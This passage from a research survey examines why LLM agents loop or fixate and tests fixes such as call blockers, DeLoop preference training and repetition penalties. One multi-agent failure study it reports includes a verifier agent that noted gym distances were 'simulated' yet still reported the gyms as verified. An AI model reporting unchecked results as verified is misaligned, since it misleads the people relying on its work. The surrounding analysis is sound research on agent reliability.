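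The researchers collected 3,132 runs, of which 1,995 failed. According to the paper's text, the models were GPT-5-mini and Claude 4 Sonnet, though some figure captions name older ones. Planning errors were the most common category for both models, at 64.9% of GPT-5-mini's failures and 46.5% of Claude's.

HORIZON is of limited use here because it has no category for being stuck. The paper's example of "history error accumulation" on the web is an agent that keeps repeating a failed click, but the judge gave that label to only 0.1% of failures in operating-system tasks and to none of the 582 failed web runs. Web agents repeat failed clicks often, so the judge probably put many such runs under other headings, such as planning error.

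In a November 2026 study, Wang, Wen and colleagues examined 95 failed runs from public collections, most of them by two systems in which several agents work together on a question. For each run, the annotator looked for the earliest error that led to the failure, any evidence against it, and the agents' response to that evidence.

| What happened before the run failed | Runs (of 95) |
|---|---|
| The trajectory contained evidence against the error | 68 |
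| An agent acted on that evidence | 7 |
| An agent, tool or verifier flagged that something was wrong | 29 |
| A response removed the faulty belief or plan | 0 |

In 41 of the 68 runs, an agent had the evidence in its input, but no agent mentioned it. In another 19, an agent acknowledged the evidence but carried on. For example, one verifier noted that some distances to gyms were "simulated" but still reported the gyms as verified.

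Detecting a loop often didn't help. One of the systems, Magentic-One, has a lead agent that tracks progress and can notice loops. When it noticed one, the agents typically made a new plan that changed the next action but kept the belief behind the loop, so the loop came back in another form. The researchers also labeled 33 runs "step repetition". Seventeen of these began with a wrong decision, seven with an invented fact and six with a misread or ignored observation, so knowing that an agent is repeating itself is little help in deciding what to correct.

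The sample excluded successful runs, and runs in which the agents noticed and fixed an error would often have succeeded. The zero in the table therefore doesn't measure how often recovery succeeds in general. The 29 runs that failed after something had flagged a problem are still informative.

The annotation is another reason for caution. Claude did all of it, with a separate instance reading each run, and the researchers have no measure of agreement with human annotators. But they did compare Claude's results with existing human labels for 88 of the runs. In 52 of these, Claude placed the start of the error within one step of the step that people had marked as decisive. In the others, it usually placed the start earlier, which is reasonable because a mistake can enter a plan some time before an agent acts on it.

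The annotator also judged which controls could have caught each error. A rule for stalled runs could have caught 38 of the 95 errors, and an independent judge that reads the evidence the agents ignored could have caught 70. These are estimates from the logs, because nobody reran the agents with these controls.

### Why fixation is harder to detect than a loop

Once a developer decides what counts as the same action and the same result, a program can find every loop by comparing log entries. It may still be unclear whether a particular loop does any harm, as with the agent checking on its copy.

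Comparing the entries in a trace isn't enough to detect fixation. Suppose step 6 had returned only "Finished", without the warning that the program has no configuration file. The agent would take the same four actions in steps 7 to 10 and get the same results, but it wouldn't be fixated, because the probabilities used earlier for this kind of search justify the first seven searches. Any rule that looks only at those four steps would give the same answer in both cases, so it would be wrong in one of them.

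A detector for fixation has to connect the warning in step 6 to the search, estimate how likely the file is to still exist, and consider the agent's other options, using only the evidence available at the time. A judge reading the whole log might praise the searches as persistence if the file turned up at step 11, but call them fixation if it never did.

Showing the judge the log only up to the step in question would reduce this hindsight. The study of 95 failures offers some support for trying this, because in 32 of the runs the contrary evidence was already there when the error began. Zhang and colleagues assessed the agent closer to the moment of decision by asking copies of it how likely it was to succeed if it continued. Their method works when the agent doubts its approach but continues anyway. It would not have flagged the search for the TEA, because an agent convinced that the item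 exists will rate the next search as likely to find it.

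## Whether larger or reasoning-tuned models get stuck less

Loops are easier to count than fixation, so most comparisons of how often models get stuck compare how often they loop. These comparisons are easy to misread because a newer model is often larger than the one it replaces, has had more training in reasoning, and writes longer thoughts. Any of these changes could explain why it gets stuck less. Some studies vary one of them and keep the others fixed.

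### Size

Chen and colleagues ran three sizes of Qwen3 on the same 300 CodeGym tasks, with the full history and with summaries at 4,096 tokens. They also report how many steps an average run took, so the loop rates can be adjusted for length. Suppose L is the share of runs that loop, n is the average number of steps, and every step has the same chance p of starting the first loop. Then:

p = 1 − (1 − L)^(1/n)

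This formula gives the fourth column of the table.

| Model and context | Runs that loop | Average steps | Implied chance per step | Tasks solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, full history | 29.0% | 12.2 | 2.8% | 31.7% |
| Qwen3-14B, full history | 33.3% | 14.4 | 2.8% | 54.0% |
| Qwen3-32B, full history | 26.0% | 13.0 | 2.3% | 46.7% |
| Qwen3-8B, summaries | 57.3% | 15.0 | 5.5% | 25.1% |
| Qwen3-14B, summaries | 42.9% | 15.3 | 3.6% | 45.1% |
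| Qwen3-32B, summaries | 38.5% | 13.5 | 3.5% | 37.7% |

The formula is rough, since looping itself lengthens runs and agents loop more in later steps. But it suggests that the 14B model looks worse than the 8B model with the full history because its runs are longer, even though its chance of looping at each step is the same.

With the full history, the 32B model looped about as often as the 8B model. With summaries, the 14B model's loop rate was 14 percentage points lower than the 8B model's. The 32B model's rate was only four points lower than the 14B model's, a difference that could be due to chance with 300 tasks. Each model wrote its own summaries, so the larger models may have written better ones or made better use of them. Giving the 8B model summaries written by the 32B model would help separate these explanations.

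The 14B model looped more than the 32B model in both settings but still solved more tasks, so less looping doesn't always mean more success. Larger models may not loop less in other environments. In ALFWorld, Qwen3-32B looped in 64.9% of runs and Qwen3-8B in 55.2%, though these figures come from separate tests whose settings may have differed.

Gemini 3.1 Pro, the most capable of the Gemini models, looped in 21.3% of runs with its full history, compared with 34.0% for Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite and 40.0% for Gemini 3.1 Flash. But compressing the history raised Pro's loop rate by the largest factor among the Gemini models, 1.9 on matched tasks. The matched tasks differ for each model, though. Pro's history grew long enough to compress on only 139 tasks, probably ones it found hard, while Flash's did on 226.

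Over all 300 tasks with compression switched on, Pro still looped least, in 34.3% of runs, compared with 36.0% for Flash-Lite and 52.7% for Flash. Pro lost nearly all its lead over Flash-Lite but kept its lead over Flash. Google doesn't publish the sizes of these models, and Flash-Lite belongs to a later version, so this comparison can't isolate the effect of size.

Pipis and colleagues and Duan and colleagues also disagree about whether size reduces looping in chains of thought.

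### Reinforcement learning can make reasoning repetitive

Cuadron and colleagues compared reasoning models with other models, so their results can't separate the effect of reasoning training from the models' other differences. A more direct method is to train one model and watch how its reasoning changes. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025) did this in *RAGEN* with small Qwen2.5 models on four tasks: choosing between two gambles, pushing boxes onto targets in the puzzle game Sokoban, crossing a slippery frozen lake, and shopping on a simulated website. The shopping model had 3 billion parameters and the others had half a billion.

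From each starting position, the model made 16 attempts of up to five turns, writing a thought before it acted on each turn. Training then made the better attempts more likely. One of the two algorithms, GRPO, scores each attempt against the others:

advantage of attempt i = (reward of attempt i − average reward) / standard deviation of the rewards

If eight of 16 attempts score 1 point and the other eight score 0, the successes get an advantage of +1 and the failures get −1. If all 16 get the same score, every advantage is 0, and the model learns nothing about the task from those attempts.

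On the gambles and Sokoban, the models improved at first and then got worse. Early in training, the model trained on the gambles reasoned in varied ways about what the names of the options might imply. Later it used the same phrases every time. The researchers call this the Echo Trap. Training rewards a line of reasoning that happened to work, the model writes more of it, and the next round of training uses that output. The spread of rewards often shrank before performance fell. In one frozen-lake run, the spread dropped sharply at training step 40, and the average reward collapsed at step 90.

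Unlike a loop, which occurs within one run, the Echo Trap involves repetition across runs, but the two can lead to similar behaviour. An agent that writes the same reasoning whatever it observes has no way to notice that a subgoal has failed.

Training only on the starting positions with the widest spread of rewards delayed the collapse. With one of the algorithms, keeping the top 75% of positions extended stable training on the frozen lake task from 100 steps to 140, and keeping the top 50% prevented the collapse.

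Wang, Wang and colleagues also trained models to act without writing thoughts. Writing thoughts clearly helped on the gambles. Models that had learned with one pair of names scored 100% on a new pair if they wrote thoughts and 81% if they didn't. When the new names suggested the wrong choice, they scored 68% with thoughts and 56% without. On Sokoban, writing thoughts made almost no difference, with scores of about 21% in both cases. When the researchers replaced the game's symbols, the model without thoughts scored 26% and the model with thoughts scored 19%.

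Thoughts in Sokoban also got shorter during training, from an average of 307 tokens to 90. The researchers suspect that a reward for finishing the task can't distinguish good reasoning from lucky trial and error. Some attempts with incoherent thoughts still earned high rewards.

### Varied thoughts that ignore the situation

A model's thoughts can vary in wording without depending on the situation. Wang, Gui and colleagues (2026), in *RAGEN-2*, call this template collapse. They separate two sources of variety in a model's thoughts with a standard identity from information theory:

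H(Z) = I(X; Z) + H(Z | X)

Z is the thought and X is everything in the model's context before it. H(Z) is the total variety of the thoughts, H(Z | X) is how much they vary across repeated runs with the same context, and I(X; Z) is how much they depend on the context.

A model that picks at random from ten stock thoughts, whatever the situation, has a total variety of log₂ 10, or about 3.3 bits, all of it in H(Z | X). A model that has a different suitable thought for each of ten equally common situations also has 3.3 bits of variety, but all of it is in I(X; Z). A developer who checks only the total can't tell these models apart. Developers often check only H(Z | X), which would make the first model look better.

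To estimate how much thoughts depend on the prompt, the researchers take a thought the model wrote for one prompt and calculate its probability under the model given each prompt in the batch. With 64 prompts, thoughts unrelated to the prompt will match their own prompt best only one time in 64. During training, this measure fell well before the success rate did, while H(Z | X) stayed high.

Wang, Gui and colleagues blame two parts of the training objective that are unrelated to the task, one that keeps the model close to its original behaviour and one that encourages variety. Each has the same strength on every prompt. When all attempts at a prompt earn about the same reward, the reward has almost no effect on training, and these two parts determine what the model learns.

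To test this, they sorted prompts into quarters by the spread of their rewards and trained a separate model on each quarter. Both success and the dependence measure fell steadily as the spread narrowed. This is good evidence that the spread matters but weaker evidence for the whole explanation, because a model trained on prompts with little spread also has less to learn from.

Filtering out prompts with little spread raised the best success rate by an average of 4 to 7 points at each of four model sizes, from 0.5B to 7B. The dependence measure correlated only modestly with success (0.39), so it is a rough warning sign.

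These two studies trained small models on narrow tasks and didn't count repeated actions within a run. Developers train large models on much more varied tasks, and the outcome depends on what the training rewards. In *SWE-Master*, for example, training made a model run commands more often.

*Demystifying Reinforcement Learning in Agentic Reasoning* (2025) gives a more favourable picture of long thinking. The strongest agents thought for longer and made fewer tool calls than weaker agents, and a higher share of their calls succeeded (more than 70%). Thinking may have helped them avoid useless calls. But the paper counts a call as successful if it runs correctly, so a repeated search that returns the same result still counts as a success.

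### The same model with thinking on and off

Many current models can act with or without a chain of thought, so researchers can compare the two modes without changing the model's training. *Computation, Not Memory* (2026) took 400 points from file-handling runs by Qwen3-8B and Qwen3.5-9B and fixed the history at each point. Each model therefore had the same record of past actions and results with and without a chain of thought.

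A readout from the model recovered the current state of the files more accurately when the model first wrote its own reasoning. This held for all four files with Qwen3-8B and three of the four with Qwen3.5-9B. Reasoning the model had written for a different history made the readout less accurate for every file, so the improvement requires reasoning about the history at hand, not just extra text.

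Another of the paper's tests suggests how poor tracking could make an agent get stuck. When its prompt included a table of the files' states, Qwen3-8B chose to check a file's status 18 times, compared with 155 without the table, and to move a file 148 times, compared with 79. The history was already available without the table, but the model apparently needed the states listed explicitly to stop checking and move files.

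Reasoning also introduced new loops, within the chain of thought itself. In 106 cases, the chain reached its limit of 3,000 tokens, and 43 of those chains ended in a repeated passage. The researchers used greedy decoding, which makes such loops more likely.

Thinking can also lead an agent to skip a useful test. *Can Small Agents Collaborate to Beat a Single Large Language Model?* (2026) describes cases in which a lead agent did worse with thinking than without it. In one pattern, the agent worked through a calculation in its chain of thought, got it wrong, and never called the code tool it used correctly when it wasn't thinking. In another, it decided that it couldn't access an online document before trying a search.

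In the case closest to fixation, the agent recalled something it already believed strongly while thinking, then searched for confirmation. Without thinking, it sent a neutral query and found the answer on the first call. The paper picked these cases because thinking had hurt performance, so they don't show how often it does.

In tests on whole tasks, models mostly did better with thinking, as in *SWE-AGILE*, but extended reasoning helped Claude Sonnet 4.5 in only some of the goal-drift tests by Menon and colleagues.

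A model can still reason in its ordinary answer when its thinking mode is off. *Thinking Inertia* (2026) therefore uses six settings, ranging from the official thinking mode to one in which the software begins the answer with "The answer is" and the model only fills in the rest. A study that relies on the official switch alone may understate the effect of thinking, since its "no thinking" runs could include some reasoning.

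### More thinking before each answer

A model may also do worse because it reasons for longer. The term "inverse scaling" first described tasks on which larger models were less accurate than smaller ones, for example because the larger models were better at imitating an undesirable pattern or followed a misleading signal. *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute* (2025) applies the idea to the same model when it reasons for longer.

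The researchers built the tasks to produce this effect, so the paper shows that extra reasoning can reduce accuracy, but not how often it does. The tasks also aren't agentic, since the model answers a question without receiving any observations that could correct a mistaken line of thought.

These results may not apply to agents, which can run a test after thinking for longer. In *ScrambleToolBench*, higher reasoning effort helped Gemini 3.1 Pro but hurt Kimi K3.1 Pro, which did more thinking in place of making observations.

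### Newer models

A newer model can be much better at a task and still loop about as often. With summaries at 4,096 tokens, Qwen3.5-9B solved 49.7% of the CodeGym tasks, about twice as many as the slightly smaller and older Qwen3-8B. Chen and colleagues found that it looped in 54.7% of runs, compared with 57.3% for Qwen3-8B. Its runs were longer, at 19 steps instead of 15, so the implied chance of starting a loop fell from 5.5% to 4.1% per step, a smaller improvement than the success rates would suggest.

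Models from about the same time can respond very differently to being stuck. *Playing With AI* (2026) tested ChatGPT 5.2, Gemini 3 and several Claude models on Zork, a text adventure from 1977. None scored more than about 75 of the 350 points. ChatGPT made the least progress and often typed long series of similar commands that achieved nothing. Only Claude gave up, using the command "I give up" to end the game when it appeared to be going in circles. If Claude did notice that it was stuck, that is better than not noticing, but ending the game also removed any chance of finding another route.

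Three recent Claude models differed in how long they kept revising their plans in *CEO-Bench* (2026), in which an agent runs a simulated company for up to 500 days. Opus 4.7 settled early into waiting and protecting its cash. Opus 4.8 explored widely at first and then became passive. Claude Fable 5 kept adjusting its plan throughout.

The harness cleared the agent's action history every simulated week and kept only the standing instructions and a memory file the agent could edit. So a long record of past actions can't explain why Opus 4.7 stayed passive, though its own notes might. These descriptions come from each model's best run out of three, so they don't show how stubborn or passive the models were in their worst runs.

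### Claude in Pokémon Red

An Anthropic employee has streamed successive Claude models playing Pokémon Red since 2025, so several generations can be compared on the same long task. Most accounts of what went wrong come from viewers. In the step counts below, a step is one round of reasoning and action.

Claude Opus 4.5 got further in the game than earlier Claude models, but then spent about 50,000 steps in a single office building, compared with 29,000 for the whole game up to that point. It needed a key that was lying on the floor, but it treated items on the floor as worthless. When it did notice the key, it often misidentified it as a character and ignored it. It eventually picked up the key for no clear reason, and later spent another 112,000 steps in a mansion full of switches and barriers.

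This is a different kind of fixation from Gemini's search for the TEA, because the key existed and Opus 4.5 was right to look for it. Opus 4.5 searched the right building but ruled out the object that was the key, because it had a false belief about what the key could look like.

Opus 4.6 reached Victory Road, the last cave, in about 30,000 steps, compared with roughly 200,000 for Opus 4.5. It then stayed there for months. The player has to push boulders onto switches in the floor, and viewers disagree about why the model couldn't. Some thought it couldn't see the switches. Others saw it write that a tile looked different and might be a switch, then decide it was decoration. It once had a useful note about what the switches looked like, but deleted it while tidying its memory.

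Opus 4.7 recognised the switches and finished the game in May 2026. It gave up on failing approaches sooner than Opus 4.5, though one viewer found it slightly more stubborn than Opus 4.6.

The model was not the only thing that changed between these runs:

- **The harness.** Opus 4.7 could zoom in on the screen, save screenshots and send longer sequences of button presses in one step. The developer had also removed some help, including a critic that used to check whether Claude was stuck. Step counts from different runs are therefore hard to compare.
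- **Vision.** A model that can see the switch no longer has to guess where it is, even if it is no better at changing its mind.
- **Memory of walkthroughs.** All the models knew a lot about Pokémon Red from their training data and may have known different amounts.
- **Luck.** Opus 4.7 never had a Pokémon that could use DIG, a move that earlier Claude models had used to leave a cave when confused, losing their progress on its puzzles.

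Most models had only one long run, so chance could explain some of the differences between them. The runs give detailed examples of fixation, but there are too few to estimate how often each model gets stuck.

### Leaving too soon

Opus 4.7's readiness to change tactics also slowed it down. When it had trouble in a dark tunnel, it left to get FLASH, a move that lights the tunnel for human players. It didn't need FLASH, because the harness already marked the tiles it could walk on. It also used extra steps going back and forth between areas it could have finished one at a time.

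However, leaving sometimes helped. Opus 4.5 had circled a gym for about 8,000 steps without noticing the tree it had to cut down. After spending 13,000 steps elsewhere, it returned and found the tree almost immediately. As with the split runs of JafariRaviz and colleagues, a fresh start may have helped it drop an earlier commitment.

A simple calculation with invented numbers shows the trade-off. Suppose a puzzle takes 30 correct steps in a row, and at each step the agent has a chance q of abandoning it and starting again from the beginning later. The average number of steps it needs, ignoring travel, is:

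steps = ((1 − q)⁻³⁰ − 1) / q

If the puzzle is impossible, the agent stays for an average of 1/q steps before it leaves.

| Chance of leaving at each step | Average steps to finish the solvable puzzle | Average steps spent before leaving an impossible one |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 35 | 100 |
| 5% | 73 | 20 |
| 10% | 226 | 10 |

An agent that abandons approaches more readily wastes less time on the impossible puzzle but much more on the solvable one. To do well on both, it has to abandon approaches at a different rate on each, so it needs some evidence about which puzzle it is facing. Leaving loops sooner is therefore a clear improvement only if the agent doesn't also abandon more of the approaches that would have worked.

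*Language Model Goal Selection Differs from Humans' in a Self-Directed Learning Task* (2026) measured both errors in a simpler setting, where people and models worked towards goals while being offered alternatives. A player's indifference point is how much better an alternative must be for the player to be as likely to switch as to stay. Players with a high indifference point are persistent, while those with a negative one switch even to slightly worse goals.

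| Player | Average indifference point | Average number of goals completed |
|---|---|---|
| Humans | 3.17 | 38.6 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 2.49 | 39.0 |
| Qwen3 32B | 2.67 | 34.1 |
| GPT-5 | 4.55 | 36.7 |
| Centaur | −1.68 | 20.1 |

Centaur, a model trained to imitate people in psychology experiments, switched goals far too readily and completed about half as many as people did. GPT-5 was more persistent than people and completed slightly fewer goals than they did. Claude Sonnet 4.5 switched in only 10 of its 40 runs, and only once in each of those, so the researchers couldn't calculate an indifference point for it. Persistence can't be the only factor, since Qwen3 32B and Gemini 2.5 Pro had similar indifference points but Qwen completed fewer goals.

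Gemini 2.5 Pro, which spent hours looking for the TEA in Pokémon, was slightly more willing than people to switch in this task. Here it received the alternatives as explicit offers, whereas in Pokémon it had to think of them itself. A model's willingness to switch in one setting may therefore be weak evidence of how it behaves in another.

### ARC-AGI-3

The fastest recent improvement is on the ARC-AGI-3 games, all of which people can solve. The ARC Prize Foundation reported that the best models scored 0.5% or less when it launched the benchmark in March 2026. By July, Claude Opus 5 had reached 30.2%. In September, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% on the foundation's standard harness and 99.9% on another that uses context-management features OpenAI designed.

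These games can lead a player to a wrong theory, like the one about comb-shaped pieces in *OPINE-World*. An agent that regularly kept such theories until the end of a game couldn't score close to 100%. Astra's result is therefore good evidence that a 2026 model can usually recover from its wrong guesses in games like these, at least with the right harness.

The scores don't measure fixation directly, though. An agent could score low because it clung to a wrong theory, but also because it misread the screen, explored too little or forgot what it had learned. Agents can also score high despite long detours if they eventually recover. The rise from March to September covers different models from different developers, so it doesn't establish whether size, reasoning training or something else was responsible.

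The 37-point gap between Astra's two scores is easier to interpret, because the model was the same in both. Managing the context differently was enough to turn many failures into successes, which is consistent with the CodeGym experiments that deleted records. Researchers would have to count repeated actions in the logs from both harnesses to find out whether repetition accounts for the gap.

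## What being stuck costs and what helps

Agents that loop waste steps and fail more often, but it is less clear whether the looping causes the failures. The best test is to stop an agent from looping and count how many more tasks it completes.

### Looping runs fail more often

Chen and colleagues compared six models' runs on CodeGym with and without a looping action (a repeated call that returns the same result as before). The harness summarised long histories in every case.

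| Model | Looping runs that failed | Other runs that failed |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 84.9% | 67.7% |
| Qwen3-14B | 70.8% | 47.7% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 61.1% | 36.5% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash | 51.3% | 23.9% |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 41.4% | 12.8% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 47.6% | 11.7% |
| Average | 59.5% | 33.4% |

Looping runs are also longer. Qwen3-8B took 10.5 more actions in a looping run than in a loop-free one, and the transcript was about 11,000 tokens longer. But looping runs contained only 6.5 looping actions on average, so about four of the extra actions were not repeats. Something else must also make these runs longer, most likely harder tasks.

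Differences in task difficulty could produce the whole pattern even if loops did no harm. Suppose half of the tasks are easy and half are hard. On easy tasks, the agent loops 20% of the time and fails 10% of the time. On hard tasks, it loops 80% of the time and fails 80% of the time. Within each group, looping doesn't change the failure rate. Yet 66% of the looping runs fail, compared with 24% of the others, because most looping runs are on hard tasks. The gap in this invented example is larger than any in the table.

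Failure can also lead to looping, because an agent that hasn't solved its task keeps running and has more chances to repeat itself than one that has finished.

### Stopping repeats without retraining

The simplest intervention is the blocker, which stops repeated calls from running. With the blocker on, Qwen3-8B ran a looping action in 5.7% of its runs, down from 57.3%. But it solved about the same share of tasks, 25.3% compared with 25.1% without the blocker. It also kept proposing repeated calls about as often as before.

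So running the repeated calls didn't cause this agent's failures. The blocker doesn't test whether the agent would do better if it used those turns for something else, because a refused call still takes up a turn. It doesn't save computation either, since the model still writes out every refused call. Qwen3-8B used about 24,900 tokens per task with the blocker and 23,900 without it.

Chen and colleagues also tried three ways to respond when a detector flags that the agent is stuck, and two changes to how the model samples text.

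| Intervention on Qwen3-8B | Runs that loop | Tasks solved | Steps per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 57.3% | 25.1% | 15.0 |
| Model criticises its own behaviour when stuck | 55.3% | 24.3% | 14.6 |
| Harness reminds the model that it is stuck | 58.7% | 23.7% | 14.9 |
| Harness ends the run when the agent is stuck | 57.3% | 21.7% | 13.1 |
| Temperature of 0.7 | 63.3% | 29.3% | 17.0 |
| Repetition penalty of 1.2 | 65.7% | 29.0% | 16.9 |

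Self-criticism barely changed the loop rate. In the 95 failed runs that Wang, Wen and colleagues studied, noticing a loop often didn't help either.

Ending runs when the detector flagged them saved about 13% of the steps, but the agent solved about 14% fewer tasks, so some of the flagged runs would have recovered. The loop rate stayed the same because the detector can act only after the agent has repeated itself.

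With the two sampling changes, the agent looped in more runs but also solved about four more tasks per hundred. Each intervention was tested only once on 300 tasks, so differences of a few points may be chance. Even so, the table shows no evidence that this agent solves more tasks when it loops less.

### Training an agent on its own loops

DeLoop tries to change which next action the model makes most probable. The training data comes from the agent's own runs, and no person or other model has to label it.

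The researchers let the agent work on training tasks, with its history compressed as usual, and flag every looping action. For each one, they look for the first later action in the same run that is neither a repeat nor the same call. They pair the two actions with the history the agent had just before it looped, and label the looping action as rejected and the later one as preferred.

In the server-counting example, the agent searches again and gets the same coordinates, then later marks that server as visited. Training on this pair of actions teaches the model that it should have marked the server instead of searching again. The researchers discard loops that the agent never escapes.

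A run doesn't have to succeed to be useful. Of the 8,000 pairs used to train Qwen3-8B, 82.6% came from runs that failed.

The training method is direct preference optimisation, a standard way to make a model prefer one response to another. For each pair, it minimises:

loss = −log σ(β × [log(π(y⁺|x) / π₀(y⁺|x)) − log(π(y⁻|x) / π₀(y⁻|x))])

Here x is the history, y⁺ is the preferred action and y⁻ is the looping action. π is an action's probability under the model in training, and π₀ is its probability under a frozen copy of the original model. The function σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ) turns any number into a value between 0 and 1. The constant β, set to 0.05, controls how strongly the loss responds to changes in the probabilities.

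At the start, the two models are identical, so both logarithms are 0, σ(0) is 0.5 and the loss is about 0.69. The loss falls when the preferred action gains probability relative to the looping action, whether the preferred action becomes more likely or the looping action becomes less likely.

Nearly all the change during training was in the looping action, whose average log-probability fell from −40.6 to −132.6. The preferred action's average log-probability also fell slightly, from −44.0 to −51.1. The expression inside σ is then 0.05 × (92.0 − 7.1), or about 4.2, which gives a loss of roughly 0.01.

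DeLoop mostly teaches the model what to avoid. Chen and colleagues checked this at 250 points where the untrained agent had looped. The trained model repeated the looping action at 6.0% of these points, down from 15.6%. It chose the recorded way out about as often as before (19.2%, compared with 20.8%). The largest change was in how often it submitted a final answer, which rose from 3.6% of the points to 24.0%.

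The preferred action still matters. When the researchers replaced it with a random action from the same history, the trained agent looped in 41.9% of runs. When they trained the model only to imitate the preferred actions, without the looping ones for contrast, it looped in 37.7%.

### What happened to success

| Model | Runs that loop | Tasks solved | Steps per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 43.7% → 2.0% | 17.8% → 19.4% | 17.5 → 5.7 |
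| Qwen3-8B | 57.3% → 6.1% | 25.1% → 25.9% | 15.0 → 4.7 |
| Qwen3-32B | 38.5% → 12.9% | 37.7% → 44.8% | 13.5 → 8.8 |
| Qwen3-14B | 42.9% → 12.3% | 45.1% → 52.3% | 15.3 → 8.2 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 54.7% → 26.0% | 49.7% → 55.3% | 19.2 → 15.0 |

DeLoop reduced looping in all five models. Success rates barely rose for the two models that solved the fewest tasks, while the other three gained between 5.6 and 7.2 percentage points.

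For Qwen3-8B, the benefit was reduced computation. On 164 of the 300 tasks, the trained agent answered within four steps on average. Both agents solved 30.1% of their runs on these tasks, but the trained agent averaged 2.7 steps and the untrained agent 13.0. Most of the untrained agent's work on these tasks, including actions that weren't repeats, made no difference to how often it was right.

A low loop rate isn't always a good sign, because an agent can avoid loops by doing very little. With a higher learning rate, the same training reduced looping to 0.7% of runs, but the agent took only 1.6 steps per task and solved 19.3% of the tasks. Chen and colleagues express the general problem as a limit:

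expected number of actions ≤ ε / δ

The limit applies to actions after the first compression. Here ε is the agent's average number of looping actions per task, and δ is the lowest chance that any given action is a repeat. If δ is 0.2, an agent that averages 0.1 looping actions per task can take at most half an action per task, on average, after the first compression. To loop less and still get work done, the agent has to get better at telling new actions from old ones.

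DeLoop seems to have achieved some of this. At steps 6 to 10, looping actions fell from 22.3% of Qwen3-8B's steps to 4.1%, so shorter runs don't fully explain the lower loop rate. But the training also discouraged useful repeats. When an earlier call had returned something different and trying again was reasonable, the agent repeated the call 36.1% of the time, down from 51.7%.

### Cause or symptom

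The results allow a rough estimate of how much looping contributes to failure. Suppose looping caused the whole gap in failure rates between looping and loop-free runs. Then preventing loops should raise success by:

expected gain = fall in the loop rate × gap in failure rates

For Qwen3-8B, this gives 51.2% × 17.2 points, or 8.8 points, but the actual gain was 0.8 points. For Qwen3-14B, it gives 30.6% × 23.1 points, or 7.1 points, and the actual gain was 7.2 points. Neither comparison is exact, because the failure rates and the gains come from different CodeGym tasks.

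By this estimate, looping in the 8B model is almost entirely a symptom of not knowing how to solve the task, and the agent still doesn't know how once it stops repeating itself. In the 14B model, the gain from stopping the loops is as large as it would be if looping caused all the extra failures. That is plausible, because a more capable agent can make better use of the turns it saves.

Another test makes the result for the 14B model less convincing. When Chen and colleagues trained Qwen3-14B on loops from Qwen3-8B, its loop rate fell to 9.3%, lower than after training on its own loops. But it solved 44.3% of tasks, slightly fewer than before training. Reducing loops was therefore not enough to raise success. Either the model's own pairs taught it something else useful, or the smaller model's pairs did damage that cancelled out the benefit of fewer loops.

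Success can also rise without much change in looping. Qwen3-8B solved 31.3% of CodeGym tasks after training only on pairs from other environments, though it still looped in 55.3% of runs. This training may have made it better at using tools in general.

Looping is probably partly a cause of failure and partly a symptom, and more of a symptom in weaker agents. The evidence that it is a symptom is stronger, because the blocker and DeLoop each removed most of Qwen3-8B's loops without making it noticeably more successful, whereas the evidence that it is a cause comes from training that changed more than the loops. Running the blocker on the larger models would be a cleaner test of whether looping causes failure, but the researchers ran it only on Qwen3-8B.

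### Results in other environments

To help Qwen3-8B in other environments, Chen and colleagues added 4,635 pairs from household tasks and command-line work to the CodeGym pairs. They call this version DeLoop-Mix. On CodeGym, it solved 30.3% of tasks and looped in 10.1% of runs.

| Environment | Runs that loop | Tasks solved |
|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld (household tasks) | 55.2% → 27.6% | 37.3% → 38.1% |
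| Open-AgentRL (household tasks in another harness) | 79.0% → 73.5% | 43.9% → 45.5% |
| AppWorld (simulated apps) | 73.7% → 40.9% | 7.0% → 5.8% |
| ScienceWorld (simulated science experiments) | 96.5% → 83.5% | 3.5% → 1.5% |

Success fell in AppWorld and ScienceWorld, even though the agent looped less. The untrained model could hardly do these tasks, so the drops may amount to only a few tasks, but they fit the idea that a weak agent gains little from looping less. Neither environment was in the training data, so the agent may also have learned to avoid repeating calls that were worth repeating there.

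The larger model again did better. After Qwen3-32B was trained only on CodeGym pairs, its loop rate in ALFWorld fell from 64.9% to 54.5%, and its success rate rose from 33.6% to 42.5%.

### Penalising repeated observations

Developers can also discourage repetition while training an agent with reinforcement learning. In *Productive State-Space Exploration for Multi-turn RL in LLM Agents*, Dupty, Guo and colleagues (2026) subtract a penalty whenever an action returns an observation that the agent has already received in that run. The penalty is one-fortieth of the reward for completing the task, so ten repeated observations would take away a quarter of that reward.

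If a run contains L observations, of which n are different, then:

total penalty = γ × (L − n)

For runs of the same length, the penalty is smallest when the agent sees as many different things as possible. Dupty and colleagues chose a penalty instead of a bonus for new observations because a bonus can reward an agent for wandering without finishing the task. With the penalty, the agent gets at most zero for exploring, so it has to complete the task to get a positive reward.

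The rule does not depend on which action the agent took. In ALFWorld, every impossible action returns the same message, "Nothing happens." The first such message in a run carries no penalty, but every later one does, even if the agent tried something different. This teaches the agent to avoid impossible actions in general as well as exact repeats.

The clearest test compared two copies of Qwen2.5-1.5B trained in ALFWorld for 100 steps with identical settings, except that only one had the penalty. The table gives results on 128 runs in rooms that neither copy had seen in training.

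| | Without penalty | With penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks completed | 34.4% | 52.3% |
| Steps that returned a repeated observation | 61.8% | 36.6% |
| Different places visited per run | 4.9 | 6.9 |
| Runs in which the agent found the object it needed | 64.8% | 85.9% |

The two agents differed in repetition before they differed in success, which supports the idea that exploration led to success. By training step 50, repeated observations had fallen to 51.5% of steps with the penalty, compared with 66.1% without it, while both agents completed about 21% of their training tasks. By step 100, the agent with the penalty completed 49.3% and the other 41.9%. Each setting had only one training run, so part of the difference may be chance.

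Chen and colleagues penalised looping actions in a similar way but got a different result. In CodeGym, their penalty reduced Qwen3-8B's loop rate from 57.3% to 15.0%, but success stayed about the same, at 24.7%. Their training rewarded the agent only for not looping, while Dupty and colleagues also rewarded it for completing tasks. The environments also differ. Much of an ALFWorld task is finding an object, so an agent that stops revisiting the same cupboard is more likely to find it. In CodeGym, the agent usually has to work out an answer, and it can avoid repeating actions without working one out.

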